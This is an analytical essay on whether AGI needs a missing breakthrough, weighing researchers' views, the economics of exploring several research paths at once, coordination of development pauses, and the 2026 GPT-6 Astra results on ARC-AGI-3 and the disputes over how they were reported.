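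He offers a hint about the mechanism. People can tell whether something is going well long before they finish, and he suspects that emotions help them do this. In terms of temporal-difference learning, they have good value estimates. But he told Patel that he wouldn't discuss his main idea publicly, so others can't assess it. He did describe the result, a system like a brilliant 15-year-old who doesn't know much yet but could learn any job.

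LLMs can already learn some things from very few examples. If a user invents a word and uses it in one sentence, a good model can usually use it correctly in the next. But they seem unable to learn a difficult and really unfamiliar skill from so few examples. ARC-AGI-3 is an attempt to measure this ability, and scores on it rose very fast in 2026.

### Rules that work for any number

Gary Marcus argues that neural networks need explicit symbols, meaning variables that can stand for anything and rules that apply whatever values those variables take. For example, a child who understands doubling can double a number they have never seen.

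In *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus describes simple networks that he trained to copy binary numbers. The training numbers were all even, so they ended in 0. A person would see the rule and copy 1101 as 1101. The networks tended to produce 1100, because their training had never required a 1 in the last place.

Marcus wants neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbolic rules. A shipping company could use a neural network to read a customer's email and fill in "weight = 3". An ordinary program would then apply a rule such as price = 5 + 2 × weight and get 11. The network can handle misspellings in the email, and the program calculates the price correctly for every weight, including those that never appeared in training.

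Many researchers agree with him. In the survey that accompanied its report, AAAI asked what percentage of an AI system's techniques would need to be symbolic for it to reach human-level reasoning, and 61.8% of those who answered said at least half. But only about 55% of participants chose to answer the reasoning questions, and it isn't clear what it would mean for half of a system's techniques to be symbolic.

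Marcus has also bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, that AI won't be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. One task is to turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary prose into a form that a computer can check. An AI that did eight of them would be very capable, but its success wouldn't show whether it needed symbols to do them.

LLMs now often write short programs to do calculations, which Marcus counts as neurosymbolic AI and as support for his position. If he is right, companies have already added much of the missing mechanism as a product feature. He can still object that the neural network controls when the program is used and may misinterpret the result. But engineers have been able to reduce the gap he identified without a new theory of the mind.

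### Creating new explanations

David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford and a pioneer of quantum computing, thinks the missing ability is creating new explanations. In *Creative Blocks* (2012), he follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued that people gain knowledge by running into a problem, guessing at an explanation and then criticizing the guess, not by collecting observations and noticing a pattern. A computer can do some of the criticizing, for example by checking a proof. But nobody knows how people come up with guesses good enough to be worth criticizing, and Deutsch expects no AGI until somebody finds out.

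*LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) makes a similar argument using terms from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Someone who knows that rain makes streets wet can deduce, on seeing rain, that the street is wet. Someone who has seen rain and wet streets together many times can arrive at the rule by induction. Someone who finds the street wet on a dry morning may guess that a water main has burst. This is abduction, which invents a cause to explain something surprising.

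Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, accepts that an LLM could plausibly have derived the consequences of general relativity from Einstein's starting assumptions, but he thinks it could not have come up with those assumptions. There was almost nothing to generalize from, because Newton's theory of gravity worked extremely well and the one known anomaly was a tiny shift in Mercury's orbit. Einstein relied instead on imagined physical situations, so Zahavy suggests that machines need world models too. However, his argument depends heavily on this single case, which is limited evidence for his claim that LLMs are "structurally incapable" of coming up with such assumptions.

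Hassabis has proposed testing whether an AI system could reproduce Einstein's discoveries, though accounts of the test differ. The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026) quotes him as suggesting "training an AI system with a knowledge cut off at 1911" and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity as Einstein did. HotNews.ro's *Șeful diviziei DeepMind de la Google estimează când va atinge AI capacitatea* (2026) gives the same cutoff and correctly dates the theory to 1915, which the newspaper misprints as 1950. But 程 (2026), in *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了*, describes a 1901 cutoff, with the system having to come up with Einstein's 1905 papers, including special relativity.

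The choice of year makes a big difference. Einstein published the idea that gravity and acceleration have equivalent effects in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to argue that gravity bends light. A system that had read everything up to 1911 would have both papers, so it would start with part of the discovery already made. With a 1901 cutoff, it would have much less help.

A judge would also need to look beyond the equations. Zahavy points out that Henri Poincaré and others used the variable for time in a moving frame before Einstein did, but Poincaré called it fictitious. Einstein said it was simply time. A machine could produce the right formula, as Poincaré did, and still miss the explanation. And if it produced a million theories and a modern physicist picked out the correct one, the physicist would have contributed much of the discovery.

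The cutoff is also hard to enforce. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a check on several models trained on historical text. The researchers measured how improbable descriptions of 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025 were under each model. The improbability began to rise around each model's cutoff date, which suggests that the cutoffs mostly work. Hassabis's test would require a stricter cutoff, because one modern introduction to a reprinted physics book could reveal the answer. People also wrote far less before 1911 than companies now use for training, so a model might fail only because it had too little training text.

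Elon Musk also objects that a machine able to match Einstein would be superintelligent, which is more than AGI requires, according to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Hassabis can answer that he defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities humans can have, and that Einstein was human. But Musk is right under the ordinary definition, because almost no physicist working in 1911 would have passed the test. Passing would be extraordinary evidence of creativity, but a machine that failed might still be able to do what most people do.

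### OpenAI's mathematics

Mathematics has provided the strongest evidence so far. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for flowing fluids and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. On October 6 it published 722 manuscripts from the same model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), they include a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the seven.

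If the main results hold up, an AI has found arguments that generations of mathematicians looked for and missed. That would be very hard to explain as rearranging what people had already written, and it would be reason enough to give up the view that AI can never do original work.

Solving Navier–Stokes still wouldn't pass Hassabis's test. He told heise that solving a conjecture isn't enough, because great scientists come up with the conjectures. NewsNowGR quotes the writer Giorgos Evangelopoulos, who says AI has become impressive at finding the needle after somebody else has built the barn and told it where to look. Mathematicians had formulated the Navier–Stokes problem long ago, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million-dollar prize for solving it.

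The distinction is less clean than it sounds. A long proof usually needs new ideas, such as a quantity that nobody had thought to measure, and some of these are small conjectures. Mathematicians will have to study the proofs to see whether they contain ideas that work on other problems. If they do, the model has produced an explanation as well as a solution.

At an event in Berlin in September 2025, Sam Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future model had worked out quantum gravity and could explain how it did so and why it had chosen that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him. The Navier–Stokes result, even if it is correct, doesn't meet that standard, because the problem was already famous.

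The solution may also be incorrect. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Even with Lean, people have to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem. The Clay institute won't award its prize until at least two years after publication, and only if mathematicians generally accept the solution. Since the model is unreleased, outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how much people steered it.

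### What 76% of researchers doubted

The most cited figure in this debate comes from the AAAI survey, in which 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 participants. About 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 19% worked in corporate research. Around a fifth were students, and just over half were in North America.

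The participants probably didn't all answer the AGI question. They could choose their topics, and only 31% chose the questions on embodied AI, for instance. The 76% therefore likely describes people who were interested enough in AGI to answer, and people who work on alternatives to LLMs may have been particularly keen to answer.

The phrase "current AI approaches" is ambiguous. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* takes it to mean language models, while TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* takes it to mean adding computing power and data to existing models. Neither reading settles whether training a model to reason, or letting it use tools and write notes, is a current approach or a new one. Respondents could easily have drawn that line in different places, because AAAI published the results in March 2025, only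 six months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

Someone can doubt that scaling alone will be enough and still expect it to succeed with ordinary improvements. The 76% figure is good evidence that many researchers rejected the simplest version of the scaling view in early 2025, but it doesn't measure how many of them believed in a missing mechanism, or which mechanism they had in mind.

### Ordinary engineering

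Each of these gaps might close without a decisive discovery. Developers can train LLMs on video and robot data, give them more room to store notes, and connect them to more programs. Transformer notes that there is little hard evidence that scaling will stop working soon, and that LLMs may reach AGI before any of the alternatives are ready.

A machine also doesn't have to learn as efficiently as a person to be useful. Suppose a model needs 1,000 times as many examples as a trainee accountant, but 100,000 copies of it can then be run. That averages out to a hundredth as many examples per copy as the trainee needs. Training a model once and copying it works for skills that many employers need, but it works badly for knowledge that only one employer has, such as which of its suppliers always delivers late, so the case for continual learning remains strong there.

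Hassabis seems to hold both views. In February 2026 he said that AI systems couldn't plan over the long term and still made mistakes in elementary mathematics, according to Mathrubhumi (2026). HotNews.ro reports that he then expected AGI in five to eight years and thought that models like Gemini would be an essential part of it, combined with the kind of planning AlphaGo used. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) gives his later estimate as two to three years, so he evidently doesn't think a missing ability has to take long to find.

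*Continual Learning* takes almost the opposite position, arguing that nobody can forecast AGI, because the score for long-term memory has stayed at zero and there is no trend to extend. That goes a bit too far, since a zero on a test can hide progress on parts of the task. But it is a fair warning against assuming that memory will follow the trend in mathematics or programming.

The engineering reply also has a weakness, because people can always apply it after an advance has been made. If a company solves continual learning next year with a clever training schedule, some will call it a discovery and others will call it good engineering. The transformer itself came from researchers trying to improve machine translation.

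### Six ideas of what people are good at

These researchers want different discoveries mainly because they explain human intelligence differently. If a girl were learning to make pancakes, LeCun would focus on her ability to foresee that the batter will run to one side unless she keeps the pan level. Sutton would point to how burning the first pancake makes her turn the second one sooner. Patel would want to know whether she is better at it a month later and still remembers how to make other foods. Sutskever would be struck that she needed only three pancakes to learn.

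A cook who has never doubled a pancake recipe doubles it when eight friends come over. Marcus would say that she has a rule and can put any number into it. Then she wonders why the first pancake always goes wrong, and guesses that the pan wasn't hot enough. For Deutsch, only this attempt at an explanation really matters, even if her guess turns out to be false.

All six descriptions of the girl are accurate. But people have all these abilities at once, so it is hard to tell from watching people which abilities the others depend on, or whether a machine with five would soon pick up the sixth.

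## The argument that many groups should explore different paths

Since nobody knows which of these abilities a machine needs first, different groups could try to build different ones at the same time. A person can support this parallel exploration without having an opinion about what the decisive breakthrough will be.

The argument for it has four premises:

1. Nobody knows which path will work.
2. The paths fail for partly different reasons.
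3. Exploring several paths costs less than the delay from backing the wrong one.
4. When one group succeeds, others can recognize the success and copy it.

### Prototypes of a fighter plane

The economist Richard Nelson studied the cost of backing the wrong path when he was at RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959), he recommended parallel projects in the early, cheap stages of a program. He thought they made the most sense when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, couldn't tell which design was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the finished system.

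In a 1961 paper he gave a numerical example, which Scherer (2011) retells and extends in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*. The Air Force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months to build and test. There is a 40% chance that the tests reveal a good design, which needs another $50 million and 20 months. Otherwise the design is poor and needs another $100 million and 50 months.

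With one prototype, the expected cost in millions is 10 + 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 100 = 90. With two, the chance that both designs are poor is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.64 × 50 + 0.36 × 100 = 88. The second prototype therefore lowers the expected cost by 2 million, and the plane is ready about seven months earlier.

| Strategy | Expected cost | Expected time | Total if each month costs $1 million |
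|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | $148.0 million |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | $138.8 million |
| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | $137.3 million |
| Four at once | $96.5 million | 43.9 months | $140.4 million |
| Up to three, one after another | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | $146.1 million |

If the Air Force would pay $1 million to save a month, it should build three prototypes at once. Scherer objected that Nelson hadn't considered building one prototype and starting another only if the first was poor. This strategy, shown in the last row of the table, is the cheapest and the slowest. It saves $10.4 million compared with building three at once but takes about 19 months longer, so it is the better choice if saving a month is worth less than about $540,000.

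The case for exploring many paths to AGI therefore depends on how much someone wants AGI soon. A person who expects it to cure diseases will place a very high value on each month saved. But if someone thinks AGI is already coming too fast for safety research to keep up, they may consider an earlier arrival harmful, and Nelson's argument gives them no reason to pay for speed.

Scherer also found that running some experiments at the same time and others later often works best. He modeled experiments that cost $1,000 each and have a 1% chance of success, where a success is worth $25,000 a year. If researchers must run them all in the first year, they should run 108, which gives them a 66% chance of at least one success. If they can spread them over two years, they should plan up to 174, for an 83% chance, because an early success lets them cancel the rest. Allowing a second year raises profits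 substantially, but allowing a third or fourth adds little.

The atomic bomb is good evidence that experts can't always predict which method will work best. In 1942 the US authorities supported five ways of producing material for a bomb, each expected to cost about $100 million, and took four of them into production. The ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge was one of the two favorites in December 1941, but engineers couldn't get it to work well enough, and officials canceled the plant in November 1942, though it later became the preferred method of poorer countries. Someone who had to choose a single method in 1941 might easily have chosen the centrifuge.

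But a single government paid for all five and could compare their results, so the bomb project supports trying several methods, though not necessarily having many independent groups. Its managers also agreed on what they needed and could weigh it. AGI researchers who can't agree on a test will find it much harder to tell which path is ahead.

### Ten groups and one assumption

Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten groups are trying to build AGI and each has a 10% chance of success. If their outcomes are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

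Now suppose all ten groups depend on one assumption, for example that a system can learn everything it needs from text. The assumption is 50% likely to be true, and each group has a 20% chance of success if it is true and no chance if it is false. Each group still has a 10% chance overall (0.5 × 0.2), but the chance of at least one success falls to 0.5 × (1 − 0.8^10), or about 45%. Adding more groups that share the assumption can never raise it above 50%.

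| Groups | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Ten with nothing in common | 65% |
| Ten that share one assumption | 45% |
| A hundred that share one assumption | 50% |
| Five on each of two independent assumptions | 56% |

The variety of approaches matters more here than the number of groups, so ten groups divided between two assumptions do better than a hundred that share one. If LLMs lack something essential, a dozen competing companies that all train them in much the same way may add little to the chance of reaching AGI.

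Variety can also lower the chance of success. Suppose one assumption is 90% likely to be true and its rival only 10%. Ten groups that all use the likely one have an 80% chance of at least one success, and moving two of them to the rival lowers this to 76%. With a hundred groups, however, moving ten to the rival raises the chance from 90% to 91%. So if the field is already large, someone who is nearly sure that scaling will work can still support spending a little on alternatives.

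In practice, approaches share assumptions to different degrees. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, an article on how to divide research effort, criticizes the habit of treating the risks of different projects as independent. Scherer warns that an organization with several parallel projects may favor one broad kind of technology in all of them. Something similar could happen with the alternatives to LLMs. LeCun's world models and Sutton's reinforcement learning are separate approaches, but both normally use large neural networks, so a basic weakness in those networks could cause both to fail.

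Chollet's approach is more clearly different. He said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2024 that training a neural network uses computing efficiently but needs a lot of data, while searching for a short program that fits the examples needs very little data but a huge amount of computing. The search becomes unmanageable because the number of possible programs grows quickly with their length. He wants to combine the two methods by having a neural network suggest which programs to try. If he is right, methods that fail for different reasons are useful partly because someone can later combine them.

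### Fame and bad luck

Even if variety is good for a field, each researcher may have a reason to choose the most popular approach. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that ambition can counteract this. According to the lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013), he thought scientists who want fame may make science more successful than those who only want the truth.

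In a simple example with made-up numbers, ten scientists choose between a method with a 60% chance of success and another with a 20% chance. If a method works, one of its users, determined by luck, gets the credit. If the scientists only want to back the best method, all ten may choose the first. Each then has a 6% chance of getting credit, while the first to switch would have a 20% chance. Scientists who want credit will keep switching until eight use the first method (7.5% each) and two use the second (10% each). If the methods succeed or fail independently, this split raises the chance that at least one works from 60% to 68%.

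This holds only if coming second is worth very little. A company with the third-best LLM can still sell subscriptions, so it has less reason than Kitcher's scientists to try a less popular approach. Competition can also lead too many groups to pursue too few approaches. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a model in which some duplication is worthwhile because it makes success more likely, but so many firms enter that they duplicate too much.

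*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) simulates scientists who test whichever method currently looks better to them and see the results of the colleagues they are connected to. If a new method is better but does badly in its first few trials, and everyone hears about those trials, everyone may drop it. Nobody will then collect the results that would correct the mistake. If news of the trials travels slowly, a few scientists will go on testing the method.

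Zollman's historical example is research on stomach ulcers. Some doctors had long suspected that bacteria caused ulcers, but a large study in 1954 failed to find any, and most researchers lost interest. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived the idea in the early 1980s and won a Nobel Prize for it in 2005.

Stubbornness can preserve variety too. A scientist with extreme beliefs won't give up on a method after a few poor results, so Goertzel, who has worked on his own approach to AGI for decades, may be useful to the field even if he is wrong. But when Zollman combined stubborn scientists with limited information, they never agreed on the better method. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he says variety should last long enough to stop people from discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they can't settle on one. *How should we promote transient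 diversity in science?* (2023) also describes the harm done when scientists are slow to accept a successful theory.

Applying the model directly to how AI research is run would be a mistake. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) tested it with other settings and found that the benefit of having fewer connections often disappears. Fewer connections help most when the methods are hard to tell apart. That may well be true of approaches to AGI, but nobody has measured it.

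AI companies also keep their methods secret but advertise their results. Everyone learns that LLMs are selling well and has a reason to imitate these companies, but few people learn the details that would help them try something different. Chollet said that the big labs had attempted his ARC puzzles and published nothing because they got bad results. Other groups may have wasted months on approaches that had already failed.

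### Chollet's five to ten years

Chollet makes a much stronger claim about the harm from this crowding. In the same 2024 interview, he said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI "by quite a few years, probably like 5-10 years". He blamed it for leading other companies to stop publishing their best research, and for creating excitement that drew money and people into LLMs, which he considers an "off-ramp" on the way to AGI. He recalled that around 2015 about a thousandth as many people worked on AI, but that progress was faster because they explored more directions.

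Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize with Chollet, said that the open sharing of research had produced the transformer, and that closed labs were now betting that they would make the next breakthrough themselves. He seems right about the transformer, since Google published the idea and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT.

The five-to-ten-year figure is much harder to defend. Chollet didn't explain how he arrived at it, and he had no count of research directions to show how far the field had narrowed. To test the claim, we would need to know how fast the alternatives would have progressed without the LLM boom, and without it many of them might have had hardly any money. Suppose, using invented figures, that rivals to LLMs once received half of a $1 billion research budget and now receive 2% of a $100 billion one. Their share is much smaller, but their funding has risen from $500 million to $2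 billion. Chollet could reply that talented people are scarcer than money, and that a graduate student who goes into LLMs isn't available for anything else.

Later events also count somewhat against Chollet. In the interview, Patel said his friends expected developers to add reasoning to LLMs within a couple of years by rewarding lines of thought that led to correct answers. Chollet thought this was "the very hard and unobvious part". OpenAI released o1-preview about three months after the interview. The model required a new idea, as Chollet had predicted, but the idea came from a secretive LLM company. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated the five-to-ten-year claim for TechRadar in October 2026, so readers may not realize that Chollet made it before reasoning models existed.

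### When more money helps

Whether money should go to many approaches or to one depends on how well researchers understand the problem. Levin and Maas (2020), in *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, use the term "surface area" for how far a problem can be divided into parts that many people can work on at once. Digging a long ditch has a large surface area because a hundred people can each dig a section, while coming up with a new idea has a small one, so a hundred people may be no faster than ten.

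Levin and Maas argue that if the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on the military uses of nuclear physics in 1932, it probably still would not have had a bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature, and nobody would have known what to spend the money on. By 1942, scientists had divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and a huge budget could speed up all of them. Levin and Maas call this later stage a "runway", a period in which an effort the size of the Manhattan Project could reach the goal within several years.

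The Manhattan Project and the Apollo program each cost about 0.4% of GDP a year at their peak. In 2020, that share of US GDP was about $80 billion. The Human Genome Project cost about $400 million a year in 2020 dollars.

Levin and Maas describe three possible situations, each with different implications for parallel exploration. They thought the field was most likely approaching a runway but still needed basic discoveries. In that case, many small groups with different ideas are valuable, and a giant project would waste most of its money. If scaling is enough, the field is already on the runway, and the best plan is to concentrate money on larger models. Or there might never be a runway, because one last discovery would suddenly make existing technology capable of AGI. It would then be hard to know whom to fund, but many different groups would at least give the discovery more places to happen.

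Levin and Maas's main evidence that no runway had yet appeared was the behavior of labs and technology companies. Almost none of the leading labs claimed to have a complete plan for AGI. No lab had even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies each spent more than $10 billion a year on research and development. They reasoned that one of those companies would have invested far more if someone could have made a convincing case that AGI was within reach.

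That evidence is out of date. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, roughly nine times the $80 billion that Levin and Maas thought effectively beyond the means of private companies. Not all of it is for AI, and much of the AI spending is for computers that serve existing customers. But even a fraction of the total would match the Manhattan Project's budget.

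Levin and Maas suggested treating a sudden rise in a lab's funding as a sign that it had found ways to use the money productively. By that standard, the spending is evidence that the field has reached a runway, but I would be wary of reading too much into it, and so were they. -

The US defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative from 1983 to 1993, in pursuit of what people would now call AGI. Levin and Maas think DARPA wrongly believed it was on the runway. Today's companies also build data centers because people pay to use their models.

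The evidence for their other signs is mixed. They wanted a formula relating resources to results, and scaling laws provide one for how well a model predicts text, but not for how well it does a job. They also wanted a list of smaller problems that would add up to AGI once solved. Researchers don't have such a list, because they disagree about whether machines need world models, continual learning or symbols.

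Backers are now betting billions on the alternatives as well, according to Transformer. Safe Superintelligence, the company Sutskever founded after leaving OpenAI, had raised $3 billion by November 2025, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). That is tiny beside $725 billion, but Levin and Maas cite an estimate that the computing for GPT-3 cost $12 million, so $3 billion would have paid for about 250 training runs of that size. Rivals to LLMs can afford to test their ideas properly, though they can't match the largest companies if an idea only works at enormous scale.

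### Large experiments and quick copying

Some ideas seem to need scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage was modest in small models and grew with size. If ten groups each have a tenth of the computing power, they may all miss an idea that one large group would have recognized. Nelson's advice assumes that cheap prototypes are informative, but prototypes of ideas that need scale might be misleading.

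One reply is to explore in stages. In 1934 the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon, and took only five of them into further experiments. AI funders could similarly pay for many small tests and give larger budgets to the most promising ideas. They would have to compare ideas at several model sizes, because one that is slightly behind in a small model but gaining quickly as models grow may deserve more money than one that is slightly ahead.

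Large companies can also copy a rival's idea quickly. In early 2025, Google DeepMind announced plans for large models that simulate the world, although world models are supposed to be one of the main alternatives to LLMs. A supporter of large labs could argue that the field doesn't need to fund outsiders heavily, since the leaders will adopt whatever works.

But somebody has to show that an idea works first. Fast copying helps the public, but if a small company spends five years on an idea and a larger one copies it in three months, investors will hesitate to fund the next small company. Secrecy protects those who take the risk, but it also prevents others from building on the idea. A prize can help by paying for an idea that the winner has to give away, as the ARC Prize does with its open-source rule, though a prize of a few hundred thousand dollars won't pay for an experiment that costs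 hundreds of millions.

### Oversight

Having more groups also makes AI development harder to oversee or slow down. Suppose several developers agree to pause, and each independently has a 95% chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all of them keep it is about 86% with three developers, 60% with ten and 8% with fifty.

Goertzel thinks open development is safer. In 2012, he and Pitt argued that outsiders can find mistakes in public code that a closed team would miss, and that small elite groups can't be trusted to know what is best for everyone. They admitted that terrorists might copy an open project, and said nobody could weigh these risks precisely.

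Goertzel updates the argument in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, using Hyperon, his successor to OpenCog. He wants it to run on ordinary computers around the world, with no central owner. Anyone could copy the code, but he expects a copy to fall behind because it would lack the whole network's knowledge and cooperation. He also expects Hyperon's reasoning to be easier to inspect than an LLM's, because much of it consists of logical steps and programs.

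He acknowledges his obvious interest in this conclusion and admits the plan's weak points. A stolen system with a tenth of the network's general intelligence might still be able to design a biological weapon, a government might rebuild the network's advantages for itself, and the richest participants might take control. The plan also doesn't guarantee variety. Thousands of contributors to Hyperon would share its basic design, so they would be more like the ten groups that share one assumption than the ten that have nothing in common.

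Goertzel and Pitt were also skeptical that governments could stop AGI. They argued that after an AGI Sputnik moment, some countries might ban the research, but others would continue because the benefits were so obvious, and treaties would take too long to negotiate. A ban that countries secretly broke could be worse than none, because it would move the work to places where people cared less about ethics. They thought an earlier ban would also fail because nobody could draw a clear legal line between AGI research and the narrow AI already in search engines and trading systems.

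The 2026 proposals are more modest than a ban. Anthropic wants the option to slow or temporarily pause the most advanced AI development. Labs in several countries would stop under the same conditions and check on one another. Anthropic concedes that comparable arms-control systems took decades to build. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which calls for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and global cooperation, according to ANI (2026). Sam Altman said he agreed. But later that month President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press (2026) reported.

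Goertzel and Pitt were right to expect reluctant governments, but they didn't foresee that the leading developers would ask for restraint themselves. They also thought monitoring AGI research would be nearly impossible. That is less true of today's largest models, which need data centers too big to hide easily. Goertzel's answer to Anthropic is that monitoring is easier only as long as AGI needs such data centers. If a small group finds a method that works on ordinary computers, there will be no large facility to inspect.

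This is probably the most serious objection to parallel exploration, because the discovery its supporters hope for could also remove the best means of slowing down. Goertzel and Pitt wanted researchers to develop AGI early, while computers were still slow enough to keep progress gradual. Companies have since built fast computers, so if someone finds the missing idea now, many companies will be able to use it at once.

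## What happened when a milestone was met: GPT-6 Astra and ARC-AGI-3

Exploring many paths helps only if people can recognize when one of the groups has succeeded. They had a chance to do so on September 3, 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, an LLM that scored within about a tenth of a percentage point of perfect on ARC-AGI-3. The test consists of unfamiliar video games that the ARC Prize Foundation designed to be easy for people and hard for AI. Within four days, OpenAI's president had spoken of an "AGI era" and Nvidia's chief executive had announced that AGI had arrived. The foundation said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

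### One model, two scores

When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March, the best model scored about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on July 24, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Six weeks later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on which harness ARC Prize used.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes both harnesses. A game can take hundreds of moves, and the harness sends the model a long series of separate requests, so it has to determine what the model retains from earlier ones. With the Standard harness, the model writes notes and chooses which ones to carry forward through the game. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's own reasoning between requests, in a form that ARC Prize can't read, and condenses long conversations so that the model can keep using them.

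Some press accounts describe the test setups incorrectly. Business Standard reports that the standard test strips out the model's memory after every move. If it did, a result of 62.7% would be astonishing, because Astra couldn't have known whether it had already tried a door. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* describes the Provider Adapter as proprietary software that rival developers can't use. ARC Prize presents it as one of its own two harnesses and documents both in its public code, although the adapter relies on features that OpenAI designed for its model.

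ARC Prize ran Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, effort hardly mattered. Astra did much better with the adapter and no extra reasoning than it did with the Standard harness and the maximum. (With the Standard harness it also did better with no reasoning than with a little, which is odd, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.)

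Live Science reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave Astra's score as 98.6%, which became 99.9% on OpenAI's website. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, attributed OpenAI's shifting figures to "benchmaxxing", or rerunning tests in slightly different ways to find the highest score. Judging by the table, OpenAI seems to have replaced the maximum-effort score with the high-effort score. Choosing the best of six results overstates a model's performance, but not by much when the worst is 96.7%. Reuel and Hardy had better grounds for complaint about Astra's reported rate of made-up answers, which OpenAI changed from 4.2% to 2.0% and then back.

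Whether Astra met the milestone depends on which harness counts. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, and Astra still earns less than two-thirds of the marks that way. But the human testers didn't have to write down their thoughts to keep them, so the adapter is arguably the fairer comparison with people. The adapter also differs from the Duke harness, which researchers had prepared using ARC-AGI-3 games.

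The harness doesn't show how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. OpenAI could have trained it on thousands of invented games in the same format, and ARC Prize's analysis doesn't address that possibility.

### Fewer moves than people

Before the March launch, the foundation had tested about 500 members of the public. Astra (with the Provider Adapter at maximum effort) used fewer actions than the median person who finished on 96.0% of levels, and averaged 51.7% fewer per level. If anything, the comparison favors people, because it excludes those who did not finish.

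ARC Prize found that once a leading model understood how a game worked, it usually played about as efficiently as people do. Its researchers had expected that even when an AI could finish a game, it would still need much more trial and error than a person.

This is a real achievement by Chollet's definition of intelligence, since the number of moves measures practice. It doesn't measure cost, though, and Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that set. The human testers cost about $18 for each game they completed, so hiring people would still have been cheaper for a client who only wanted the games finished.

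Astra's notes give some idea of how it played. In a game with extending and rotating parts, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which records a sequence of changes to the parts colored 8 and 10. In another, it noted the turn, the player's coordinates, what the player was carrying and which way they faced. ARC Prize calls this a symbolic world model, because Astra had turned a picture into objects and rules it could use to plan.

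However, the evidence is clearest in the Standard harness, where Astra did worse. The notes there show what the model carries forward, whereas much of the thinking behind the 99.9% score is hidden.

ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a more elaborate harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze with guards, Astra wrote a program to find its way, then others to handle combat and predict the patrols, and another to check its predictions against the game. The human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize attributes these results to the model and its tools together.

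### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model saturates ARC-AGI-3. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's launch materials make no formal claim to have reached AGI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters at a briefing that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* quotes a report in which Brockman calls AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing".

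Fortune (2026) reported that Brockman also said AGI had come in bits and pieces, though he had originally predicted one big moment. He had perhaps the best opportunity of anyone to announce a decisive breakthrough at the launch, but he told reporters that there hadn't been one.

Earlier in the year he had expected AGI to do almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer. Astra doesn't appear to meet that standard, which was set before the launch. Business Standard reports that it scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, up from 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can complete a multi-step business process, it scored 41.4%. These are good scores for a model, but a 41.4% success rate is far from "almost any" task.

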